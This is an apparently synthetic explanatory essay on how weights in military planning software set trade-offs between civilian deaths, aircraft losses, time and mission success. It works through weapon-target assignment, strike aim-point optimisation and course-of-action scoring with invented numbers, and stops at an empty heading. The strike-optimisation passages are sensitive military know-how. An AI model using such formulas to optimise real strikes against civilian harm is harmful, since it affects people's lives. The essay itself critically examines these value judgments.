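# Objective-function weights in military planning software as preset value judgments

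## What does military planning software optimise?

Military planning software helps a headquarters decide how to carry out a mission. It takes in data about friendly units, the enemy, the terrain and the task, searches through possible plans, and returns the best one or the best few. A computer needs a numerical definition of "best", so the designers write a formula, called the objective function, that gives each candidate plan a single number. The software looks for the plan with the highest number, or the lowest if the formula measures undesirable outcomes.

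Each thing the formula counts is a criterion: the time a plan takes, the aircraft it will probably lose, its chance of success, the civilian deaths it will probably cause. These come in different units, and nobody can add hours to aircraft. The usual remedy is to fix a range for each criterion, from the worst value to the best (ten hours to two, say), and to convert every plan's result into a figure between 0 at the worst end and 1 at the best. The formula then multiplies each figure by a weight, a number for how much that criterion counts, and adds up the products. For a plan $p$ and $n$ criteria:

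$$S(p) = w_1 v_1(p) + w_2 v_2(p) + \dots + w_n v_n(p), \qquad v_i(p) = \frac{x_i(p) - x_i^{\text{worst}}}{x_i^{\text{best}} - x_i^{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $x_i(p)$ is the plan's raw result on criterion $i$ (such as eight hours or two aircraft), $v_i(p)$ is that result on the scale from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the weight, which sets how much the criterion counts. Designers often choose weights that add up to 1. To score a plan, the software multiplies its 0-to-1 result on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds up the products.

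This invented example uses the formula. The ranges run from ten hours to two, from four aircraft lost to none, and from a 50 percent chance of success to certainty. Converted values are in brackets.

| | Time | Aircraft lost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast plan | 4 hours (0.75) | 2 (0.50) | 90% (0.80) |
| Careful plan | 8 hours (0.25) | 0 (1.00) | 80% (0.60) |

With weights of 0.5 for time, 0.2 for aircraft and 0.3 for success, the fast plan scores 0.715 and the careful plan 0.505. Swap the weights on time and aircraft, and the careful plan wins by 0.73 to 0.64. The enemy, the aircraft and the weather are the same in both calculations. (Weights and ranges together fix an exchange rate, which is how much of one criterion the formula will give up for a unit of another.)

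A constraint is a limit that a plan must satisfy regardless of its score. If the planner rules out losing more than one aircraft, the software excludes the fast plan whatever the weights. A default is the value a setting has unless someone changes it. If the default weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the fast plan ranks first until someone adjusts them.

### Weapon-target assignment

Deciding which weapons to use against which targets is a classic problem of operations research, and its formula is the simplest to take apart. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives the standard version:

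$$\max \sum_i a_i \left( 1 - \prod_j (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le D_j$$

The chance that one weapon of type $j$ destroys target $i$ is $p_{ij}$, so the target survives one shot with probability $1 - p_{ij}$. If the plan fires $x_{ij}$ such weapons at the target and the shots are independent, the survival probabilities multiply, and one minus their product is the probability that the target is destroyed. The formula multiplies this probability by the target's value, $a_i$, and sums over all targets to give the total value the plan can expect to destroy. The constraint limits the plan to the $D_j$ weapons of type $j$ in stock.

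Suppose the software has two identical missiles to assign to two targets. A radar has value 10, and each missile fired at it has a 0.6 probability of destroying it. A truck has value 3, and the probability is 0.9. The first missile at the radar adds 6 to the expected value destroyed. A second would add only 2.4, because the first may already have destroyed the radar, while firing it at the truck would add 2.7. The software therefore assigns one missile to each target. If the truck's value were half a point lower, at 2.5, a missile fired at it would add only 2.25, and the software would assign both missiles to the radar.

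Norkin also formulates the problem as minimising the value that survives, which yields the same plans. He adds a constraint for targets that a force must hit with near certainty, and includes weapon cost as a second criterion. One way to handle cost is to solve the problem repeatedly under different spending limits. This traces the Pareto front, the set of plans that cannot do better on one criterion without doing worse on another. The quicker way is to combine both criteria into one score.

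*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes members of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, uses an objective function that adds the surviving value of the targets to the cost of the weapons used. Neither term has a multiplier, which amounts to a weight of one on each, so the balance between them depends on the units somebody picks for target value and weapon cost. The output is a table of zeros and ones that matches weapons to targets. The method is for networks without a central command node, where each armed platform has data only on its own weapons and kill probabilities. The only information all the platforms have in common is the list of targets and the value attached to each.

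In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, set out a score for every pairing of a missile-defence interceptor with an incoming threat. The score is a weighted sum of the distance between the two, their relative speed, the threat's priority and its relevance to the mission. The software minimises this sum and all four weights are positive, so whoever enters the priorities must give urgent threats low numbers. Autenrieb and Ostermann consider such weights brittle and object that choosing them forces "a fixed trade-off" on every engagement.

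### Route planning

A route planner takes a start, a destination and a map of dangers, and returns a list of waypoints. The objective function in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) penalises path length and threats. The threat penalty is zero while the drone stays outside a set safety distance. Inside that distance, it grows steadily as the path gets closer to the threat, and a path through the centre incurs a fixed penalty.

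Planning software can also represent danger as a predicted probability. *A Quantum Tunneling and Bio-Phototactic Driven Enhanced Dwarf Mongoose Optimizer* (2025) defines the risk of a stretch of route as the probability that each threat point destroys the aircraft, averaged over short sub-segments.

Planners sometimes combine several criteria into one number for reasons that have little to do with flying. *CICDWOA* (2026), a study of drone routing that is not specifically military, combines path length, flight height and smoothness into a single weighted score so that it can rank search algorithms on the same scale. It also turns the ban on hitting obstacles into a very large penalty within the score. A constraint handled this way becomes a criterion with an enormous weight, and it holds only as long as the penalty is large enough. Researchers can instead search for the Pareto front. The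 literature review in *MOAR Planner* (2026), a civil project on inspecting infrastructure by drone, lists planners of both types.

### Courses of action

A course of action is a candidate plan for a whole mission that sets out which units do what, where and in what order. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how a staff arrives at one. The staff first analyses the mission to establish the objectives, limits and resources. It then develops several feasible courses of action and analyses them through wargames and risk assessments. The planning phase ends with the choice of one. Automated generation hands much of this phase to software, which produces a short list of plans, usually with scores.

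The scoring methods of fielded systems are mostly secret. Park and colleagues, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, write that public technical detail and evaluations remain limited. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Thunderforge, a system from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, but does not give its objective function, if it has one. Two American regional commands began piloting Thunderforge in March 2025 for wargaming, course-of-action generation and theatre-wide planning.

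An open example comes from Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*. Their benchmark, COA-Bench, represents a course of action as a chain of actions with optional branches, such as a reconnaissance flight that decides between a strike and a withdrawal. Each plan gets a quality score:

$$q = 0.5\,e - 0.3\,c - 0.2\,r$$

where $e$ is effectiveness, $c$ cost and $r$ risk. The three numbers are the default weights. Vidra and colleagues stress that the benchmark is synthetic and is no operational planner, so the weights are evidence of how researchers build such scores and of nothing more. One of their results does bear on what a score counts. They let a simulated enemy choose among eight sampled plans in each of 50 scenarios, at first by quality alone and then by a mix of quality and fit with army doctrine. The added criterion changed the enemy's choice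 in 56 percent of the scenarios.

Military staffs were adding up weighted scores by hand before they had software to do it. In *Fuzzy AHP Model for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations* (2025), Maathuis and Ambtman described weighted numerical comparison as the most common technique for comparing courses of action. Officers assign weights to the criteria during mission analysis and total the scores. Maathuis and Ambtman's software also totals weighted scores, but it derives the weights by asking specialists to compare the criteria in pairs. The criteria are simplicity, manoeuvre, security, surprise, stealth and proportionality. The software treats proportionality as one of six terms in a sum, although it is also a rule of the law of war, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage.

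In the demonstration, a fictional terrorist group plans to kill a president with a drone during a speech. Of the three candidate plans for stopping the attack, the highest ranked was to infect the drone's control station with malware that sends the drone off course. The other two were to black out the capital's power grid so that the organisers cancel the speech, and to jam the drone's radio and satellite links.

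### Engineer, operator, commander

Three people produce or use a planning tool's score, and they rarely meet. The engineer writes the formula long before the operation, without knowing the place or the enemy, and decides what counts as a criterion, how to measure it and what the default settings are. The staff officer or operator enters the units, the task and an estimate of the enemy, and adjusts any settings the engineer has left open. The commander chooses from the results and is responsible for the decision.

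Commanders traditionally guide their staff through the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation should achieve and broadly how. Officers argue about what it implies for the plan. Someone has to translate the intent into numbers before an objective function can include it. Otherwise, the software uses its existing numbers in place of the intent. In Maathuis and Ambtman's demonstration, a cyber specialist, a military operations specialist and a military lawyer made the translation. Their comparisons produced the weights, and they advised the commander on the result.

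### Mosaic warfare

The formula matters more as the number of possible plans grows and the staff shrinks. Mosaic warfare, a concept from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would take both changes a long way. It would replace some large, self-sufficient units with many small ones, which a writer in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, likens to tiles that a commander can combine when and where he chooses. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a study that DARPA sponsored at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, proposes directing such a force through "human command and machine control". The commander states the tasks, estimates the enemy's strength and releases units for use. The software queries each unit about what it can contribute, much as a ride-sharing service matches drivers to passengers, and assembles courses of action from the responses. Very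 junior leaders could then run complicated operations with little or no planning staff, and the software would make the comparisons that a staff would have argued over.

Clark and colleagues tested the idea in three wargames, set around 2035, with a simple stand-in for the control system. Commanders stated their priorities and tolerance for risk, and each turn the system offered three courses of action. A commander who disliked all three could not build a fourth by hand and had to change the orders and run the system again. To speed up the choice, each option had a "figure of merit", a unitless number that combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with how closely the package met the commander's orders. The teams focused on this number when they chose, although Clark and colleagues did not consider it a true measure of capability. Participants also tended to accept the proposed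 force packages without much questioning, which Clark and colleagues attribute to the crudeness of the mock-up. Officers with a realistic tool and real lives at stake might well question the packages more.

### Facts, predictions and judgments of worth

A figure of merit combines measurements and predictions with value judgments. The length of a route can be measured on a map. The 0.6 chance that a missile destroys a radar is a prediction that can be checked with enough test firings. The radar's value of 10 may also include a prediction, for instance that losing the radar will blind an air-defence battery for two days, but somebody still has to decide what two days of blindness are worth. The weights are purely value judgments. If a plan loses more aircraft than the software forecast, the forecast was wrong, but the number lost cannot show that 0.2 was the wrong weight to put on aircraft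 losses.

Other settings are harder to classify as fact or judgment. A drone's safety distance depends partly on how accurately it can fix its position, which engineers can measure, and partly on how much danger is acceptable, which is a matter of judgment. Someone also has to choose the ends of a range, such as a worst case of four aircraft rather than eight, even though they look like data. If a tool prints only one score per plan, the person choosing a plan sees none of this. Evaluating an objective function therefore means asking whether each number is a fact or prediction, which events could prove wrong, or a judgment of worth, and who made each judgment.

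## What does a weight say about the worth of a life, an aircraft or a minute?

A weight of 0.25 on civilian deaths sets the value of a life only in combination with the range for deaths and the weights and ranges of the other criteria. The following example is invented, but the arithmetic is the same in any tool that adds up weighted scores.

Planning software has to choose between three ways of destroying a missile launcher on the edge of a town. Its objective function has four criteria, and on each of them less is better: minutes until the strike, own aircraft lost, the probability of failure and civilian deaths. Losses and deaths are expected values, averages over all the ways the operation could go, so a plan can lose 0.2 aircraft. The best value of every criterion is zero. The worst values, which set the ranges, are 60 minutes, two aircraft, a probability of failure of 1 and 20 deaths.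 The software divides each result by its range before weighting it, and the lowest total wins:

$$L(p) = \frac{w_1 x_1(p)}{R_1} + \frac{w_2 x_2(p)}{R_2} + \dots + \frac{w_n x_n(p)}{R_n}$$

Here $R_i$ is the range of criterion $i$. (When the weights add up to 1 and the best values are zero, this total is one minus the score $S(p)$ defined earlier, so both formulas rank plans the same way.) The table gives each plan's results and, in brackets, each result divided by its criterion's range.

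| | Time | Aircraft lost | Chance of failure | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 12 min (0.20) | 0.2 (0.10) | 10% (0.10) | 6 (0.30) |
| Plan B | 36 min (0.60) | 0.2 (0.10) | 15% (0.15) | 1 (0.05) |
| Plan C | 24 min (0.40) | 0.8 (0.40) | 10% (0.10) | 1 (0.05) |

With every weight set to 0.25, plan A totals 0.175, B 0.225 and C 0.2375. The software recommends A, which is the fastest plan and kills the most civilians.

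### The exchange rate

Each expected death adds 0.25/20, or 0.0125, to a plan's total. Each minute adds 0.25/60, or about 0.0042, so one death counts as much as three minutes. Each aircraft lost adds 0.125, as much as ten deaths. These rates follow from the weights and ranges; nobody entered them directly.

The same reasoning works for any two criteria. If a plan gets worse by $\Delta x_i$ on criterion $i$ and better by $\Delta x_j$ on criterion $j$, its total stays the same when

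$$\frac{w_i \, \Delta x_i}{R_i} = \frac{w_j \, \Delta x_j}{R_j}$$

Setting $\Delta x_i$ to one unit and solving for $\Delta x_j$ gives the exchange rate, the number of units of $j$ that count as much as one unit of $i$:

$$E_{ij} = \frac{w_i \, R_j}{w_j \, R_i}$$

For deaths and minutes in the example, this is (0.25 × 60)/(0.25 × 20), or 3.

Economists call this quantity the marginal rate of substitution. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, similarly describes a value trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. *A Value-Based Hierarchy of Objectives for Military Decision-Making* (Nelson, 1991), a US Air Force thesis on ethics in military decisions, draws such trade-offs as indifference curves, lines through all the outcomes that a decision-maker finds equally good.

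Designers can publish a formula without working out how it trades one outcome against another. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculated these trade-offs for nine published formulas used to train self-driving cars. It compared a trip that arrives, a trip that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked, and worked out the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Seven of the nine formulas scored the crash above staying parked. Even under the strictest formula, driving scores at least as well as staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where a crash matters less.) All eight research teams that described their method had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the car drove acceptably,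 which doesn't require anyone to check how the formula weighs a crash against other outcomes.

The same thing happened to the United Nations' Human Development Index, which governments watch closely and which combines life expectancy, education and income. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that the 2010 version valued an extra year of life expectancy at 51 cents of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and about 9,000 dollars in the richest countries. That version multiplied the components instead of adding them as before, which sharply lowered the value of a year of life in poor countries. The reports that publish the index had never explicitly discussed these rates.

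### Equal weights and the choice of range

Setting equal weights is a value judgment, even though it looks neutral. It equates the full ranges of the objectives, so an hour's delay, two lost aircraft, certain failure and twenty dead civilians all count as equally bad.

Suppose an engineer decides that no sensible plan would kill more than ten civilians, and cuts the range for deaths from 20 to 10. All four weights stay at 0.25, so they still look even-handed on the settings screen. But one death now counts as much as six minutes, and Plan B ranks first. The engineer could have had the same effect on the ranking by keeping the old range, raising the weight on deaths to 0.4 and lowering the others to 0.2.

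| Weights (time, aircraft, success, deaths) | Range for deaths | A | B | C | One death equals | One aircraft equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 20 | **0.175** | 0.225 | 0.2375 | 3 minutes | 10 deaths |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 10 | 0.25 | **0.2375** | 0.25 | 6 minutes | 5 deaths |
| 0.3, 0.05, 0.25, 0.4 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.2425 | **0.185** | 4 minutes | 1.25 deaths |

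The last row shows the settings of a planner who is more willing to risk aircraft, and Plan C ranks first under them. Each of the three plans is "best" under settings that a reasonable person could defend.

Ranges can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Analysts often take the range from the plans under consideration. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) calls this a local scale. Suppose the software sets the top of the range for deaths at the death toll of the deadliest plan on the list. With plans A, B and C, the top is six deaths and B ranks first. Then somebody adds Plan D, which matches B except that it would kill 20 civilians. D ranks last, but adding it extends the range to 20 deaths, and A overtakes B.

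In Monat's example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars that cost between 15,900 and 16,100 dollars. On a local scale, the 200-dollar gap covers the full range of price scores. The cheapest car wins with 7 points out of 10, against 4.1 for the runner-up, although it beats neither rival on fuel economy, performance or style. By the exchange-rate formula, this buyer would pay only about 7 dollars for an extra mile per gallon.

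### Importance

Most people who weight criteria do so by importance. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, written at the US Military Academy at West Point, object that importance weights have no mathematical definition. A commander who says that civilian lives matter twice as much as time has not said how many lives or how much time, so the comparison could be between twenty deaths and an hour or between one death and a week. A usable question would specify the amounts, such as how much more it would be worth to reduce deaths from 20 to zero than to reduce the time from 60 minutes to zero. Decision analysts call the answer a swing weight because it values the swing from the worst end of the range to the best.

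When the range changes, the weight must change too. Monat's rule for straight-line scales is to multiply the old weight by the new range divided by the old range, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1. Halving the range for deaths should therefore cut the weight on deaths from 0.25 to 0.125. After rescaling, that weight becomes 0.143 and each of the others becomes 0.286. A death is then worth three minutes again, and Plan A ranks first again.

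People adjust much less than this. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested two ways of asking for weights and found that people adjusted too little with both. Monat, reviewing their results on a scale where 0 means no adjustment and 1 the full correction, puts the average at 0.34. The amount of adjustment depends on how people are asked. In Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), the figure was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 when they gave swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs. In DARPA-sponsored experiments, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had college students weight criteria for apartments and for the location of natural gas plants, and the ranges barely affected the weights. Students choosing apartments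 are a weak guide to officers choosing plans, but people adjusted too little across the studies that Monat collected.

Monat proposes fixing the ends of each range from experience, so that people can keep a stable sense of what is important. Plan D would then no longer change the ranking. But importance would still depend on which ends somebody chose, and ten deaths and twenty are both defensible choices.

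### What the formula leaves out

If the designers leave a criterion out, its weight and its exchange rate against every other criterion are zero. If they leave deaths out of the invented example and give each of the three remaining criteria a weight of one third, plan A totals 0.133, B 0.283 and C 0.3. A's total would be the same if it killed 600 people. Knox and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from earlier work on AI safety, write that an omission "implicitly expresses indifference" to whatever the formula does not measure. The omission need not be deliberate. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research showing that firms often compare strategic options on too few criteria.

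A separate check for civilian harm before scoring can keep out the worst plans, but civilian deaths still have a weight of zero among the plans that pass. With a limit of ten expected deaths, all three invented plans would pass, and the software would pick A by a wide margin. Ozdemir (2013) relies on something like this check in *Evaluating Courses of Actions at the Strategic Planning Level*, a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology. The thesis ranks ten fictional air campaign plans on 23 measures, from friendly losses to the weather, none of which counts harm to civilians. Ozdemir assumes at the outset that the plan's legitimacy is acceptable.

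Designers can also count an outcome twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving formula with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs, both of which count damage to the car. A planning tool that scored both aircraft losses and the total cost of the mission would count each lost aircraft twice. Anyone who looked only at the weight on aircraft losses would underestimate how strongly the formula favors saving aircraft over other goals.

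### Is the twentieth death as bad as the first?

Dividing by the range scores deaths on a straight line, so the twentieth adds as much to the total as the first. This is a moral position, even if a designer chose the formula because it was the simplest. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports a talk in which the psychologist Paul Slovic described two views of how people ought to value lives. In the first, every life has equal value, which gives a straight line. In the second, large losses threaten the survival of a group or society, so later deaths count for more. Slovic said that people's behaviour follows neither view. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), he describes people who would exert great effort to save one victim but grow numb to individuals who are "one of many". A scale fitted to such reactions would probably flatten out, with each further death adding less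 than the one before.

A designer who wants later deaths to count for more could square the 0-to-1 figure for deaths. With equal weights and a range of 20 deaths, the twentieth death then counts as much as almost six minutes. But squaring leaves the ends of the scale at 0 and 1, so the first death now counts as much as nine seconds. To avoid that, the designer would also have to give deaths a much larger weight.

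The shape of the scale also determines how the software treats rare disasters. Plan B's one expected death could mean that one person will certainly die, or that there is a 1-in-20 chance of killing twenty. On a linear scale, both add 0.05 before weighting. If the software squares the scaled toll of each possible outcome before averaging, the certain death adds 0.0025, while the 1-in-20 chance still adds 0.05, twenty times as much. Keeney (1980), in *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities*, proposed combining a model of the direct personal impact of deaths with a separate model of their indirect impact on society.

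The experts who advised Ozdemir chose a nonlinear scale for friendly losses. On this scale, a plan that loses nothing scores 1, one that loses 30 percent scores 0.5, one that loses half scores 0.05 and one that loses everything scores 0. Each percentage point of losses between 30 and 50 therefore lowers the score 22.5 times as much as each point above 50. There is a military reason for this, since Ozdemir treats 50 percent as the level beyond which losses affect the future of the plan, but the results are still odd. Friendly losses carry the largest weight of all 23 measures, about 0.214, yet losing the whole force instead of half of it lowers a plan's overall score by only 0.011. Moving most of the first phase's flights from daytime to the middle of the night raises the overall score by 0.03.

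With a curved scale, the exchange rate between two criteria depends on how many deaths or losses a plan already involves, because the slope of the curve replaces $1/R_i$ in the formula.

### Wrong forecasts

All of these calculations assume the predictions are correct. Suppose the casualty estimate left out an apartment block, and Plan A should be expected to kill 12 civilians. Its total rises from 0.175 to 0.25, so B, at 0.225, should have ranked first. Cutting the range to ten deaths also raised A's total to 0.25 and ranked B first, but better intelligence can correct the casualty estimate and not the range.

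Standard decision analysis separates predictions from value judgments. In the procedure that Nelson takes from Keeney, the decision-maker assigns probabilities to events in one step and values to their consequences in another. Using a weight to correct a forecast mixes the two. A planner who suspects that the software predicts only half of all civilian deaths can double the weight on deaths relative to every other weight. If the error is the same for every plan, the plans will rank as they would with correct estimates. But the weight no longer shows what anyone thinks a life is worth, and if an engineer later corrects the estimates, the formula will give deaths twice the intended weight.

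Calling a tool objective also makes it harder to tell calculation from value judgment. *A Quantitative Decision Support Model to Aid Selection of Combat Aircraft* (Filcek, 2001) presents a tool that "objectively compares" packages of combat aircraft for the US Air Force. Its weights come from several rounds of questions to a panel of planning experts. The tool applies the same formula to every package, but the panel's answers are still judgments of worth, however many planners share them.

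### When the weights change nothing

Arguing about weights can be a waste of time. If one plan is at least as good as every other on all criteria, and better on some, it ranks first under any set of positive weights. Even without such a plan, the disagreement may be too small to change which plan is chosen. Parnell and Trainor record the disagreements about weights that a group cannot settle, check whether they affect the result, and report that the preferred option often stays the same. Monat thinks that analysts get weights systematically wrong, but agrees that the errors often don't change the outcome.

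Whether this is true of a particular decision is something a staff can test. The first step is to delete every plan that another plan equals or beats on all criteria. If only one is left, the weights are irrelevant. None of the three invented plans drops out, so the next step is to vary a weight and find the point at which the choice changes. Let the weight on deaths be $w$ and split the rest equally among the other three criteria. Plans A and B then have equal totals when

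$$0.4 \cdot \frac{1-w}{3} + 0.3\,w = 0.85 \cdot \frac{1-w}{3} + 0.05\,w$$

which gives $w = 0.375$. Below that, A wins; above it, B does. A commander need not have any opinion about the number 0.375. The question behind it is whether to accept 24 more minutes and five more percentage points of risk of failure in order to spare five lives.

Ozdemir ran this kind of test on the ten fictional plans, changing one weight at a time and rescaling the others in proportion. A group of measures covering force protection, losses and the enemy's reaction has a weight of 0.5, and the winning plan keeps its lead until that weight drops to about 0.23. (The thesis names COA1 as the new winner, but its scores for each group of measures put COA7 first.) The weight on surprise can take any value without changing the winner, so a staff would waste time debating it.

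Changing one weight at a time can miss a plan that could win. In the invented example, if a staff starts from equal weights and halves and doubles each in turn, A and B both win at some point but C never does. C wins only when several weights change together, for example with less weight on aircraft and more on deaths. A more thorough test starts by asking what limits everyone can accept. Suppose they agree that each weight should lie between 0.2 and 0.3. The difference between two plans' totals changes linearly with the weights, so it is enough to check the six extreme combinations, in which two weights are 0.2 and two are 0.3. Plan A wins all six, and therefore wins at every combination in between. With limits of 0.05 and 0.4, B and C each win at some weights within them. The range for each measure needs the same test, since A loses even at equal weights if the range for deaths is ten.

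If the software also generates the list of plans and returns only those that score best under its default weights, B and C may never appear, and A will look like a safe choice whatever weights the staff tries. The staff would have to rerun the whole search with other weights and ranges to find out whether better plans exist under them.

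## Which weights do military planning tools use?

A staff can test a formula in this way only if it knows the weights. Published descriptions of planning models often list the criteria without the weights, or give the weights without justifying them. The models also differ in how they treat harm to civilians, partly because they are used for different decisions. A tool for choosing targets affects civilians more than one for choosing which ship fires.

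### Civilian harm as a weight or a limit

Dillenburger (2012), in *Minimization of Collateral Damage in Airdrops and Airstrikes*, put harm to the surroundings directly into the formula. Part of this doctoral dissertation, written at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, looks for the best point to aim a bomb at when the target stands near buildings that the planner wants to spare. Aiming a few metres to one side may save a school, but it lowers the chance of destroying the target. The objective function has two criteria: the probability of destroying the target, $f_1$, and the collateral risk, $f_2$:

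$$f_2 = c_1 P_1 + c_2 P_2 + \dots + c_n P_n$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that the strike destroys object $i$, and $c_i$ is the value that a planner gives to that object. Dillenburger calls these values "typically subjective". In the main example all 20 objects have a value of 1. Unless someone changes these values, a full school counts the same as an empty shed, and the collateral risk is the expected number of objects destroyed.

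Dillenburger formulates the problem in several ways, and each requires a different choice from the planner.

| Form | What the software does | What somebody must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality first | Minimises collateral risk among aim points with an acceptable chance of destroying the target | The lowest acceptable chance |
| Collateral first | Maximises the chance of destroying the target among aim points with an acceptable collateral risk | The highest acceptable risk |
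| Weighted sum | Maximises $w_1 f_1 - w_2 f_2$ | The two weights |
| Multi-objective | Finds the Pareto front | One aim point from the front, afterwards |

The first two are versions of goal programming, which turns one criterion into a constraint. The multi-objective form still contains preset value judgments, because the collateral risk depends on the values assigned to objects. If a planner raises the school's value from 1 to 10, the Pareto front itself can change.

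To show how the weighted sum works, Dillenburger gives the chance of destroying the target a weight of 3/4 and collateral risk a weight of 1/4. One destroyed building then offsets an increase of 33 percentage points in the chance of destroying the target. Under these weights, the best aim point has a 69 percent chance of destroying the target and destroys 1.41 other objects on average. When the software uses no weights and instead requires at least a 50 percent chance of destroying the target, it picks an aim point that destroys an average of 1.04 other objects.

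The weights can also determine whether the formula favors attacking at all. Not firing destroys nothing and scores zero, while the 69 percent aim point scores about 0.17. If the weight on destroying the target drops below about 0.67, both aim points score below zero and rank below not firing. Dillenburger offers the three-to-one weighting only as an illustration and gives no reason for it.

Limits also have problems. Under a cap of 0.2 on collateral risk, no military gain can justify a risk of 0.21. Dillenburger tried this cap on 100 randomly generated scenes. In one of them, the software met the cap by aiming almost 27 metres from the target with a weapon whose assumed lethal range was five metres. On average, aiming straight at the target gave a 26 percent higher chance of destroying it than the capped plans, and a 176 percent higher collateral risk. Compared with plans that required at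 least an 80 percent chance of destroying the target, aiming straight at it gave a 14 percent higher chance and a 41 percent higher collateral risk.

An error in the damage forecast can have as much effect as a change of weights. US guidance at the time treated everything inside a weapon's radius as destroyed and everything outside it as safe. In another 100 trials, the estimated chance of destroying the target under this assumption was 37 percent above the average of three more gradual damage models, and the estimated collateral risk was 51 percent below their average. If these errors were the same for every aim point, they would have the same effect on a weighted sum as nearly tripling the weight on destroying the target relative to the weight on collateral risk.

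A better set of options can make the weights almost irrelevant. In one of Dillenburger's examples, planners want a 90 percent chance of destroying the target. Two small, accurate weapons achieve this with over 70 percent less collateral risk than one large weapon. Hardly any weighting of these two criteria would rank the large weapon first, although adding a third criterion for the number of weapons used might.

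The dissertation also covers a more urgent decision, in which soldiers have called for air support and the pilot isn't sure whether the people below are fighters or civilians. The pilot can strike, leave or wait for another report. Dillenburger assigns a penalty of $c_w$ to waiting and $c_s$ to striking an illegitimate target. The pilot should fire, at the latest, when the probability that the target is illegitimate falls below $c_w/c_s$.

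Dillenburger mostly sets this ratio at 0.01, so bombing the wrong people is as bad as waiting for a hundred more reports. If each report is right 75 percent of the time, the probability that the target is illegitimate drops below 1 percent once the pilot has five more reports of "legitimate" than of "illegitimate". With a ratio of 0.1, three more would be enough. The model also assumes that leaving a legitimate target is as bad as striking an illegitimate one, so it equates leaving soldiers without air support with bombing civilians, however many people each error affects. Dillenburger notes that if one error were worse than the other, firing and leaving would need separate thresholds. The chapter makes many assumptions in order to stay unclassified, so its numbers don't show what pilots or their commanders use.

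### Priorities instead of weights

Some designers rank the criteria and avoid choosing exact weights. Newman, Rosenthal and colleagues (2009), in *Optimizing Assignment of Tomahawk Cruise Missile Missions to Firing Units*, describe a planner developed largely at the US Naval Postgraduate School. A strike coordinator, usually a mid-ranking naval officer, has a list of targets and has to decide which ships will launch the missiles. Interviews with coordinators, their commanding officers and senior naval officials produced eight objectives, in this order:

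1. Leave as few missile requirements as possible unassigned.
2. Avoid ships that are busy with other duties.
3. Use ships that will soon leave the area.
4. Leave the remaining ships with similar numbers of missiles.
5. Spread the main launches across designated ships.
6. Spread the backup missiles in the same way.
7. Avoid using a more capable missile than the task needs.
8. Keep the most valuable possible salvo for a later strike.

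The software can optimise the first objective, hold that result fixed, optimise the second, and continue down the list. No improvement in a lower objective can then make up for the slightest loss in a higher one. For example, leaving one missile requirement unassigned is treated as worse than any imbalance between the ships' stocks. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that this can rule out sensible compromises, in which a small loss on a high priority would allow a large gain on a low one. They address this by letting the higher objectives fall short of their best values by a set fraction, but someone has to choose that fraction too.

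The other method is a weighted sum in which each weight is much larger than the next. It gave the same results as the strict ranking in all 35 main test problems. The article doesn't list the weights. Newman and colleagues write that setting them always takes some subjective judgment. They see this as a difference between operations research and physics, because their models involve "people, not particles".

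Even a strict ranking of objectives contains weights, because somebody has to decide how to count within each objective. The first objective counts every missile requirement as one, and the software must assign either all of a task or none of it. A task with a main missile, a spare and a backup therefore counts three times as much as a task with a single missile. If the ships can't cover both, the software drops the single-missile task, even if its target is more important. Newman and colleagues say the objective could be modified to include each task's importance.

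They also compared the software with plans that coordinators had made by hand in 13 scenarios from two naval exercises. The hand-made plans left requirements unassigned in ten scenarios, up to eleven in a single scenario. The exact methods left none and also did better on the other objectives that applied. Such plans rate better under any positive weights, so the software's advantage here came from its search, not from how it ranked the objectives.

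None of the eight objectives includes civilian harm. This omission is easier to defend here than in a tool that chooses targets, because the strike plan already fixes what each missile will hit. Changing which ship launches a missile probably makes little difference to people near the target. Coordinators can override the software by excluding a ship or assigning a task to a particular one. These overrides add constraints but don't change the objectives, whereas a planning tool tested at MIT for several unmanned vehicles let operators change the criteria themselves. Newman and colleagues consider overrides essential because, in their experience, planners distrust tools they can't control and find ways to avoid them.

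### Weights from stated trade-offs

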